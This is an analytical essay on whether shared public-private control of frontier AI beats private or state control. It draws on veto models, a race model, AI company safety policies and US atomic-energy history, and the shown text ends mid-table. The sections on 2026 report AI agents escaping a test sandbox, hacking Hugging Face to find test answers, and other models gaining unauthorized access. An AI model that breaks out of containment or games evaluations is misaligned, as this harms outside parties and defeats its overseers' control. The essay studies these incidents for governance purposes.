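# Whether shared public-private control of frontier AI beats purely private or state control

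## Private, state and shared control of frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building them. In the United States, a handful of private companies do most of that work, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Private and partly private firms also lead in China, but the state directs them more closely. Some of these companies aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed people at nearly all mental work. Governments have begun to treat the models as a matter of national security as well as commerce. Both facts raise the question of who should control frontier AI.

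Under private control, companies decide what to build, release and sell, subject only to laws that apply to businesses generally. Under state control, a government owns or directs the developer and makes the main decisions. Under shared control, also called hybrid control, a company and a government each make some of the main decisions. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, found no consensus among specialists in AI governance about which of these would work best.

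### Five elements of control

A developer's or government's control over frontier AI can be divided into five elements: ownership of the developer, funding, custody of the model weights, release authority, and authority over permitted uses. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever holds a copy of them can run the model. Release authority is the power to decide whether, when and to whom a model becomes available.

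| Element | Private control | Shared control | State control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Private shareholders | Usually private shareholders, sometimes with a state stake | The state, or a contractor it directs |
| Funding | Investors and customers | Private money plus contracts, grants or public investment | The public budget |
| Custody of weights | The company | Either side, or both | The government, or a site it guards |
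| Release authority | The company | The company, after government review or consent | The government |
| Permitted uses | The company's terms of service, within general law | Terms that the two sides negotiate | The government |

Shared control includes arrangements as different as a company having to show officials its models before launch and a joint body in which officials and executives plan training together. Anyone judging shared control therefore has to specify which elements of control the government and the company each hold.

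Ownership is the most visible of the five, but it can be a poor guide to the rest. In 2025 the American government gained more say over U.S. Steel with one share than over the chipmaker Intel with 9.9% of the company. It received the U.S. Steel share, a "golden share" with veto rights, when Nippon Steel of Japan bought the company. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025), the government can use it to block several kinds of decision, including transfers of production or jobs abroad, material purchases of competing American businesses and certain plant closures. Two months later the government became Intel's largest shareholder. That stake came with no board seat and no other governance or information rights, according to S&P Global, and SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the Commerce Department plans to vote its shares with Intel's board.

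*Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, in The Cairo Review, treats custody, release authority, access and final decision rights as the real issue, and formal seizure of a company as only the extreme end of a continuum. Two American disputes of 2026 fit that description, since neither concerned who owned the company. Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over permitted military uses, and the government's temporary restriction on an Anthropic model raised the question of who had authority over its release. A government could also come close to state control by monopolizing the computing power that frontier training requires. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that this could in effect let it ban such training outside its own project, and likens the result to nationalization, although the companies would stay in private hands.

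### Soft nationalization

The researchers Cheng and Katzke use the term "soft nationalization" for the middle ground between private and state control, where the government increases its control over companies through rules, contracts, shares or pressure without fully owning them. They describe thirteen sets of policy levers open to the American government, most of which range from mild to severe. Oversight might range from monitoring usage and incidents to placing officials permanently inside a laboratory, like the resident inspectors at nuclear plants. The government might ask for an advisory role in management, or it might install directors and executives, as it did at the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008. It could require reports on computing power, then permits, and finally take over the large clusters. Other levers act on staff (security clearances, limits on travel),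 research (classification), customers and cybersecurity. The financial levers range from a minority stake, through a golden share, to a majority holding like the one in General Motors in 2009.

Few of these measures change ownership. Most give the state more control over custody, release or permitted uses while private investors continue to pay most of the costs, which is a large part of the measures' appeal to governments.

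Cheng and Katzke expect the US government to combine policy measures as its security worries grow, and to nationalize outright only as a last resort, mostly for practical reasons. The industry has more than $1 trillion of private funding, the big technology companies have tied their frontier laboratories closely to the rest of their business, and a takeover would meet heavy legal and political resistance. This seems right for a government that is moderately worried. Critics reply, convincingly, that a government that believed superintelligence was close would find a way past the legal and economic obstacles.

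The term also fits mild measures poorly, since most industries have reporting duties and government contracts, and nobody calls that nationalization. Cheng and Katzke accept that the label doesn't suit many of the individual levers. The R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, has the opposite concern, that "hard" nationalization and "soft" forms such as equity stakes share some of the same dangers. "Soft nationalization" is therefore most useful as a name for the build-up of many levers over time.

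### Racing, misuse and power concentration

Racing means developing AI faster and less safely because a rival might get there first. Companies race under pressure from competitors, shareholders and limited cash, and Belfield adds that some of the harm they risk would fall on others. A national project does not face this commercial pressure. But it may alarm other states, which can respond by racing too or by threatening conflict, so a government that ends a race between its own companies may start or worsen one between countries.

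AI can be misused in two ways. Outsiders may steal a model, or get access to it as customers, and use it to do harm. The people who control the model may also use it against others, for instance to manipulate voters or watch political opponents. Belfield scores theft by outsiders and misuse by the deployer separately for a private, a national and an international project. The national project ranks best on security against theft and worst on misuse by the deployer, while the private project ranks last on security and in the middle on misuse by the deployer. These rankings are one researcher's judgements and are not based on measurements. The pattern is still plausible, because the clearances and secrecy that keep spies out of a government site also keep journalists out.

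Power concentration occurs when a small group gains so much capability that others can no longer check it. It overlaps with misuse by those in control, but a group can hold unchecked power for years before abusing it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* points out that if a company is becoming extremely powerful, its government can take it over by force or threaten to, but a government's own project faces no such limit at home. Other countries might restrain a government project by threatening war or withholding components for chipmaking.

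Concentrated power is dangerous even if the people who hold it are no worse than anyone else. Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, compared a society's decision-makers to investment managers of varying ability. Splitting a fortune among many managers gives the same average return as entrusting it to one, but the returns vary less because they don't depend on one person's ability. Sah also supposes that a bad enough result could damage the capacity to recover. In that case, the concentrated arrangement does relatively worse over time because it is more likely to produce such a result.

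### The argument for sharing and the worry about it

The argument for shared control is that companies and governments each have strengths the other lacks. The companies have most of the talent, chips and data, and investors ready to pay for more, but they have no mandate to make decisions for a whole society and are poorly defended against serious attackers. When Belfield wrote in 2024, no company met the third of five security levels set by the research organization RAND, which meant that none could be expected to stop a cybercrime syndicate, let alone a hostile state. A democratic government has the mandate and the security services, but it has little recent experience of running large enterprises, and buying the companies at market rates would cost trillions. Shared control could combine the state's legitimacy and security with the companies' skill and speed. It would also let each side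 check the other, since engineers could refuse an improper order and officials could halt a reckless launch. If officials could see what every leading company was doing, each company would have less reason to cut corners for fear that its rivals were doing so.

One objection to shared control is that it could combine the faults of private and state control, and so be worse than either. A company wants revenue and protection from competitors, while a government wants capabilities and can classify what it does with them. Once the government is a customer, partner or shareholder, it has reasons to go easy on the company, and a company that depends on government contracts and permits has reasons not to refuse the government's requests. Secrecy then hides what both are doing. A private company acting alone has no police or army, and a state agency acting alone must find its own technical talent.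 These limits protect the public, and a close partnership could remove both, along with the regulator's independence from the company.

Both arguments depend on whether each party would in fact refuse the other.

### The dual veto

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that private companies open to investors worldwide develop AGI under government rules. In later discussion, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described the proposal as "something of a dual veto structure", since a step would need the consent of both the corporation and its host government, whereas a state-run project modelled on the Manhattan Project would need only the government's. He said that the potential for more checks "may exist", but that the issue is complicated.

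Sah and Stiglitz (1985) worked out the underlying logic in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, which models an organization of two people who judge projects imperfectly. Suppose each approves a given project with probability *p*, independently of the other. If both must approve, the project goes ahead with probability *p*². If either can approve it alone, the probability is *p*(2 − *p*). Requiring two approvals therefore lets through fewer bad projects but also rejects more good ones.

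The same reasoning works when the two parties have different error rates. Suppose a company wrongly approves 20% of harmful acts and a government 30%, while the company wrongly blocks 10% of good acts and the government 20%. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. The chance that both approve a harmful act is the company's error rate multiplied by the chance that the government approves *given that the company has*. If the two judge independently, that is 0.20 × 0.30, or 6%. If the government approves every harmful act the company approves, it is 0.20 × 1, or 20%, the same as if the company decided alone. Good acts also need both approvals, so with independent judgments 0.90 × 0.80, or 72%, get through and 28% are blocked.

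| Who decides (illustrative figures) | Harmful acts that go ahead | Good acts that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Company alone | 20% | 10% |
| Government alone | 30% | 20% |
| Both must consent, judging independently | 6% | 28% |
| Both must consent, but the government follows the company on harmful acts | 20% | 28% |
| Either can go ahead alone, judging independently | 44% | 2% |

Compared with company control alone, an independent government veto stops another 14 in every 100 harmful acts but also blocks another 18 in every 100 good ones. If harmful and good proposals are equally common, the veto does more good than harm once the average harm is about 1.3 times the average benefit. If only one proposal in ten is harmful, the harm has to be nearly twelve times the benefit. A dual veto would therefore suit decisions about a model that might help someone build a biological weapon, but not routine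 product updates. If the government merely follows the company's decisions on harmful acts, the veto is never worthwhile, because it still blocks good acts without stopping any more harmful ones.

Shared control depends heavily on the company's and the government's checks being independent, and work on nuclear security suggests that independence may be hard to achieve. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that adding security forces at nuclear sites could increase the risks they were meant to reduce. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, summarized Sagan's three mechanisms. Supposedly separate safeguards can fail from a common cause. People check less carefully when they know that others are checking too. People are also tempted to take more risks when a system feels safer. All three mechanisms apply fairly readily to AI. Officials who rely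 on a company's own test results will inherit its mistakes, each side may expect the other to catch problems, and a company may launch a doubtful system because the government has reviewed it.

This can undermine a second check to varying degrees. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that such arguments call for careful thought about numbers and do not rule out a substantial benefit from more guards. A simple calculation supports Bunn's view. Suppose the company approves 20% of harmful acts, and the government approves 60% of those, twice its usual rate. Then 12% get through, compared with 6% at the government's usual rate and 20% with no government check.

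A second approval also takes time. Sah observed that coordination almost always causes delay, which is probably more harmful when conditions change quickly. So in a race, the pressure to approve decisions without careful review will be strongest when that review matters most.

### Where a veto fails

These calculations cover only honest mistakes. Sah and Stiglitz deliberately left incentives out of their model, and a dual veto is weakest when both parties benefit from approving something harmful. Suppose a government wants a model to identify its domestic critics, and a company wants the contract. Both gain and the people who lose have no vote, so requiring two approvals gives no more protection than requiring one.

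Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, showed more generally that a new veto player changes nothing if its preferences lie within the range of existing veto players' preferences. Tsebelis calls such a player "absorbed". A French president from the same party as the parliamentary majority is absorbed. François Mitterrand was not absorbed when he faced a right-wing majority, and he refused to sign its ordinances. The majority then passed the same measures as ordinary laws, which the president could not veto. A government refused by one company might similarly take its business to a competitor.

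Custody also limits shared control, because a party that can act alone does not need anyone's consent, whatever the contract says. Britain's Thor nuclear missiles, which arrived from 1958, had a dual-key system that relied on physical custody. Britain owned and manned the missiles, as a minister told the House of Lords (Hansard, 1983), while an American force had custody of the warheads, so neither country held a complete weapon. By contrast, anyone with a full copy of a model's weights and enough chips can run the model alone. If only the company holds the weights, the government's veto depends on its power to punish the company afterwards. If each side has a copy it can run without asking, the arrangement matches the last row of the table, in which 44% of harmful acts go ahead.

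The effect of shared control also depends on which actions need both sides' consent. Tsebelis stresses that more veto players make the status quo harder to change. Whether that is good or bad depends on what the status quo is. A rule that both sides must agree to release a model protects the public from a hasty launch. If the same rule applied to withdrawing a model, a harmful one would keep running for as long as either side profited from it.

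Three questions apply to any arrangement, real or proposed. Who can, in practice, stop an action by saying no? Do they decide independently, with their own evidence and no stake in the other side's answer? Who outside the arrangement can see what is happening? When the company and the government want the same harmful thing, only a court, a legislature, the press or another country is left to object, and they can object only to what they know about.

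## Competing private companies: the American frontier developers in 2026

The American frontier companies come closer to private control than any other leading developers. Investors and customers fund them, they control access to their own model weights, and they normally don't need outside approval for a training run or an internal test.

Control of frontier AI in the United States is mostly, but not entirely, private. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act now require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, an obligation beyond those that apply to businesses generally. OpenAI has also accepted a form of supervision. Officials including California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, cleared its restructuring in 2025, and in return it signed a binding agreement with security commitments, including an internal committee that reviews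 each model's safety (Shopifreaks, *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack*, 2026, relaying reporting by Politico). The federal government has also limited model releases at times. Still, the companies make most of the decisions, so their record in 2026 is the best available evidence on how private control performs.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of how competition affects safety. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The maximum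 *μ* represents how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. If *μ* is low, a weak team can overtake a strong one by skipping precautions.

Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. For companies, enmity could stand for lost profits, or for a belief that the rival would use the technology badly.

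The simplest version assumes that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose all *n* teams choose the same safety level *s*, so that each wins with probability 1/*n*, and one of them considers cutting its level by a tiny amount *ε*.

- Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning in a rival's place is worth *s* × *e*, because the AI works with probability *s* either way and the team gains *e* if the AI is its own. The expected benefit is therefore *εse*/*μ*.
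- With probability 1/*n* it would have won anyway, and in that case it has added *ε* to the risk of disaster for nothing. The expected cost is *ε*/*n*.

Teams keep cutting safety until further cuts would do them more harm than good. They stop at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or stay at full safety if that number is above 1.

If *μ* = 1 and enmity *e* = 1, two teams give *s* = 1/(1 × 2) = 0.5, so the race ends in disaster half the time. With four teams, *s* falls to 0.25 and the risk rises to 75%. Extra competitors raise the risk because each team is less likely to win, and so has less to lose by being reckless. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams take full precautions and four teams run a 50% risk of disaster.

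Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. A team that knows only its own capability *x* chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), so weaker teams take more risk. If every team knows every capability, the strongest always wins and chooses *s* = *Δ*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, where *Δ* is its lead over the runner-up. The table applies their formulas with *μ* = 1.

| Chance of disaster | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
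|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Four teams, *e* = 1 | 75% | 80% | 80% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Four teams, *e* = 0.5 | 50% | 68% | 61% |

Knowledge of capabilities raises the risk in every row, which surprised the authors. Fewer teams are usually safer, so merging rival projects would usually help. But when skill matters far more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability, extra teams lower the risk, because the winner is more likely to be a strong team that didn't need to take risks.

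The model is too simple for its percentages to serve as forecasts. It has one race, one winner and a single disaster that ruins everyone equally, whereas real companies release one AI system after another, lose customers after accidents and get sued. The result about information concerns capabilities, and it gives companies no reason to hide their safety measures from each other. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could agree to take more precautions than they otherwise would in the race, and such an agreement would presumably require each team to see what the others were doing.

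The formula *s* = *Δ*/*e* is the part of the model most useful for 2026. It implies that a leader can be careful only if it is well ahead of its closest rival.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. The company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts. It replaced that promise on February 24, 2026 with the third version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which separates the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt whatever its rivals do from a more ambitious list it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it can't commit to following that list on its own.

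Its main reason is a collective action problem. Overall risk depends on every developer, so if one paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an unnamed executive who told TIME more bluntly that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead." The article also reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

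In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also described practical difficulties. The capability thresholds meant to trigger new safeguards had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models had come out. The US government had shown little interest in safety rules. A few of the most demanding safeguards may be out of reach for any company acting alone. RAND had described security against the top-priority operations of the most capable states as "currently not possible", and thought it would probably require help from national security agencies.

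The argument about rivals is close to what Armstrong and colleagues' model would predict, and it is reasonable for a single company. But every other company can make it too, and if they all do, nobody pauses. Anthropic also conceded that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the commitment before the commitment had been tested. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, counts this among many abandoned commitments and asks how far the company broke its word. Anthropic would prefer third parties to govern all the frontier developers and decide whose safety arguments are good enough, which amounts to admitting that private control can't solve this problem by itself.

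Some conditional promises remain. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will match their standard or delay until it does. If a single rival adopts a better safeguard at a similar cost, Anthropic will try hard to catch up but won't necessarily delay. The first promise nearly restates the rule *s* = *Δ*/*e*, since the company will be careful when its lead allows. Anthropic judges for itself whether it has a lead. It had revised the policy four more times by July 2026 but kept the appendix on competitors.

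### Twice as fast

A little over eight months after the policy changed, the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's staff had spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the calculation includes other companies' models. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI helping with the research.

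Speed alone does not show that a company is racing, because it could double its pace and its precautions together. METR had planned to examine how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, which bears more closely on precautions. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic dropped that check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. So outsiders know roughly how fast the company is moving, but not whether its safety work is keeping up.

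It's hard to say how the acceleration will affect the race. If AI does more of the research, a leading company might pull further ahead, and a larger lead would give it more time for precautions. But a lead that grows by itself is also more valuable, so companies would have more to lose by being second. If every company speeds up equally, the gaps between them stay the same and each has less time to test its models.

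Competition can also improve safety. Anthropic hoped that its 2023 policy would start a "race to the top", and within a few months OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks. Some companies later built filters like Anthropic's to guard against biological weapons. Anthropic says these voluntary standards informed the laws in California, New York and Europe, and that it put its own stronger safeguards in place in May 2025 at a reasonable cost. Anthropic is not a neutral judge of its own influence, but the order of events supports its account. A single national laboratory would have had nobody to copy. However, rivals have tended to copy affordable measures, and Anthropic withdrew its promise of a pause, which could have been very expensive.

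### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 OpenAI lost control of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human direction, while testing their cybersecurity skills. The agents escaped a test environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. California later alleged in a complaint that the intrusion involved about 700 agents and lasted roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

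Hugging Face said the agents accessed five customer datasets, but that its other customer-facing models, datasets and applications were unaffected. Its investigation indicated that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI said the incident did not affect customer data, presumably meaning data belonging to its own customers.

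No person told the agents to attack anyone, so this was not misuse in the usual sense. But a company that can't keep its agents inside a test can't be sure of keeping dangerous capabilities away from people who want them. The failure harmed an outside firm, which fits Belfield's point about risks falling on others. The models were experimental and under internal evaluation, so a rule that required approval only before release would not have prevented the attack.

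OpenAI disclosed the break-in on July 21 and published a fuller report on August 26. It promised more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring. On November 16 Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, the nonprofit and the business it oversees, in San Francisco. No court has ruled on the complaint, which alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (quoted in Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). It also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of them.

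OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seemed to single out the company for a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) also reports him saying that since July the company had, among other steps, published technical and independent reports and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from its instructions.

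The reply has some merit. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organisations' systems. All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner, which told the models they were in a simulation when a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic reported three of the cases on July 30, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, having searched about 141,000 records. It missed the fourth and found it in August while gathering records to share with METR. A wider search of about 481 million records found no others as serious. An industry-wide problem doesn't excuse OpenAI, but it makes it less likely that one company's carelessness is the full explanation.

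The timing suggests that one company's public failure can push its rivals to look for failures of their own. The fourth case suggests that having to show records to an outsider also helps.

California's suit is compatible with private control, since its main claims rest on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, which apply to businesses of every kind. But it shows how late general law takes effect. The suit came four months after the attack, and it concerns conduct that officials could hardly have stopped in advance, because they didn't know about it. The financial penalty could also be small. The Unfair Competition Law allows $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, so if a court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the total would be $400,000. A court might count violations very differently, and the state also seeks restitution, the surrender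 of any profits from the alleged violations and binding orders to change OpenAI's practices. Those orders would matter far more than the fine, and they would give a judge some say over how OpenAI runs its tests, moving the company another step away from purely private control.

Boone reports that at least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over harm to chatbot users. A group of states has also demanded more information about the July breach, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

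### Low risk, for the wrong reason

Companies also publish their own assessments of how dangerous their models are. Anthropic's policy calls for a risk report every three to six months, and METR reviewed parts of the August 2026 edition. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the company's claim that misalignment, in which models pursue aims their developers did not intend, posed little risk of catastrophic harm.

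Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of the company's safeguards or its success in training models to behave well. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

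This is more worrying than the word "low" implies. A model that is safe because it can't do much harm becomes less safe as it improves, and METR estimated in November that improvement has roughly doubled in speed. In a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low from the models Anthropic had on July 15. But it thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

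METR's reviews are the closest thing in this case to an independent second opinion, but Anthropic set the terms. For the October review, METR's staff worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company had the right to redact their text or veto its publication. It did neither, and the reviewers say its feedback changed none of their conclusions. METR had much better access for its speed estimate, but Anthropic redacted parts of that report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep out "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

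The reason is fair, and Armstrong and colleagues' result about information gives it some support. But it also means that competition between the companies reduces what the public can check. METR can embarrass Anthropic but has no power to stop a launch. It disclosed that it took no payment from Anthropic beyond free use of the company's models, that one team member had received and declined a job offer there, and that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

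### Who can overrule the chief executives

OpenAI and Anthropic both have unusual governance arrangements meant to restrain their leaders. Under terms OpenAI announced in October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors of the for-profit OpenAI Group and can remove them. The Foundation then held about 26% of the shares, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the rest. Almost the same people sat on both boards at first, so the Foundation provided little independent oversight.

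In November 2023, the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered them jobs. Within five days Altman was back, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him were leaving the board. The board had the legal power to dismiss him, but the employees and Microsoft were able to force a reversal, and many of them stood to gain financially from the company's growth.

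Anthropic gives a similar role to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect a majority of its directors. Under the arrangement Anthropic described in 2023, a large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust's rules without the trustees' agreement. The Trust has never had a public confrontation like OpenAI's, so it's hard to know what would happen in one.

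Most safety decisions at Anthropic don't need approval from its board or the Trust. Under the February policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff, make the "ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. The board and the Trust hear about it afterwards. They have to approve a risk report only when the company justifies going ahead largely by arguing that its models add little to the danger rivals already pose. This exception is sensible because it puts a second check on the argument that does most to keep a race going. But the board can rewrite the policy after consulting the Trust.

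None of these people answers to the public. Directors and trustees might stop a chief executive from betraying the company's mission, but they are poorly placed to object if the company as a whole becomes too powerful. The agreement California extracted in 2025 goes a little further because it gives an elected official a way to enforce safety promises, although OpenAI's own committee still reviews its models.

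### Rivalry as a check on power

Defenders of private control argue that the companies check each other. Customers and staff can leave a developer that behaves badly, and a company that tried to use its models against the public would face rivals with systems nearly as good. Selling access also spreads the benefits. The accounting firm KPMG, for example, is bringing Claude to its workforce of more than 276,000. An agency working in secret would lack this commercial reason to share what it built, and would probably not match the pace that METR measured. That pace would be very valuable if powerful AI brings medical or scientific advances.

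These are real advantages, and the check on power is probably the most important. It works less well against harms that all the companies profit from, and customers can act as a check only on what they can buy. METR looked at data on unreleased models as well as released ones. If a company's best model can speed up the company's research, the company may at some point gain more by keeping the model for itself than by selling access, and rivals would then find out late how far behind they were.

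The rivalry that checks a leading company's power can also make the race less safe. Rivals restrain the leader only while its lead, *Δ*, is small, but in Armstrong and colleagues' model with full information, a small *Δ* makes the leader cut its precautions. A large *Δ* allows the leader to be careful but leaves no rival close enough to restrain it. Competing companies can avoid this trade-off only if they care less about who wins, or if someone outside the race makes them all take precautions that none would take alone.

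## State monopoly and then licensed industry: American atomic energy, 1942 to 1974

The United States government took control of atomic energy during the Second World War and kept a near-total monopoly until 1954. It then moved to partly shared control, licensing private companies to build nuclear power stations under its supervision. This history helps to show which problems of competing companies disappear when the state takes over and which remain.

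### The wartime project

The Manhattan Project, which the Army ran from 1942, built the first atomic bombs for about $2 billion. The Army owned the plants and decided what they would make, but hired companies to run most of them. DuPont built and operated the plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington state. Tennessee Eastman and Union Carbide ran uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and the University of California managed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. DuPont asked for only one dollar above its costs, but insisted that the government protect it against damage claims.

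The Manhattan Project relied on companies for much of its expertise. It still counts as state control because the contractors had no say over what the bombs were for and couldn't sell them to anyone else.

### What the 1946 Act reserved to the state

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* seemed to make the state monopoly permanent. It created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a civilian body of five members whom the president appointed with the Senate's consent. Only the Commission could legally own plants able to produce enough fissionable material for a bomb within a reasonable time. Fissionable material, mainly plutonium and enriched uranium, sustains a nuclear chain reaction. Others could keep smaller research facilities, but the Commission owned any fissionable material made there and had to pay for it.

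Companies could still operate the Commission's plants under contract. They had to submit to frequent inspections, follow its safety and security rules, and get permission before subcontracting any of the work.

Congress was equally strict about information. All data on making atomic weapons, producing fissionable material or using it for power became "restricted data" unless the Commission decided that publishing it was safe. Contractors couldn't show restricted data to anyone the FBI hadn't investigated. Passing on the data with intent to injure the United States could carry the death penalty. Congress also abolished patents on inventions useful only for weapons or for producing fissionable material.

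Commercial uses needed a licence. Before the Commission could grant one, Congress had to receive a report on the likely social, political, economic and international effects and then be in session for 90 days. Congress has imposed nothing comparable on AI developers.

### A race without competing companies

The scientists who pressed for the Manhattan Project feared that Germany would build a bomb first, but the German army gave up on an industrial bomb programme in 1942. By the end of 1944, American intelligence officers had found papers in Strasbourg that showed how little the Germans had achieved. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, left the project because there was no German bomb to deter, but hardly anyone followed him. The Army tested a bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, and American aircraft dropped two on Japan in August.

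The war with Japan and the money already spent were both reasons to continue. Some of the leaders also had the Soviet Union in mind. Rotblat later recalled that General Leslie Groves, the project's director, had said privately in March 1944 that its main purpose was to subdue the Soviets. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team that knows it is far ahead can take more care, but the Americans did not slow down after learning that they were far ahead of Germany.

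The stockpile then grew under the Commission, as declassified government figures show.

| Year | American nuclear warheads |
|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 |
| 1946 | 9 |
| 1948 | 50 |
| 1950 | 299 |
| 1955 | 2,422 |
| 1960 | 18,638 |
| 1967 | 31,255 |
| 1974 | 28,537 |

The Soviet Union first tested a bomb in August 1949, so the American stockpile grew from 2 to 50 while no other country had a bomb. Outside researchers estimate that the Soviets had about 1,600 warheads in 1960, less than a tenth of the American total. Fear of the Soviet Union explains much of the growth, but the United States built far more warheads than it needed to match the Soviets. The Army, Navy and Air Force competed for nuclear missions. In 1952 the Commission opened a second weapons laboratory, at Livermore in California, partly to give Los Alamos a competitor.

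The 1946 Act did let the president stop the Commission from making weapons, because it required his express consent at least once a year. Presidents kept giving it. They were the officials most responsible for keeping up with the Soviet Union, so they had the least reason to refuse.

### Licences for companies and a limit on their losses

Officials soon saw civilian reactors as a race too. In 1953 Thomas Murray, one of the commissioners, warned of a "nuclear power race" and predicted that countries short of energy would drift towards the Soviet Union if the Soviets won. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–1999* (Walker 2000) describes this fear as the main reason the United States hurried to develop reactors, since it had no immediate need for nuclear electricity. Walker was the official historian of the agency that later took over the Commission's regulatory work.

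Congress replaced the old law with the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, which opened much of the technical data to industry and let companies own reactors. A company needed a permit to build a plant and, once it was complete, a licence to load fuel and run it. The government kept control of weapons throughout, and it still owned the reactor fuel, which it lent out. Congress ended the requirement for government ownership of the fuel in 1964, according to notes on the federal code reproduced by CustomsMobile.

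| Element of control | All atomic energy under the 1946 Act | Civilian power after 1954 |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership of plants | The Commission, apart from small research facilities | Private and public utilities |
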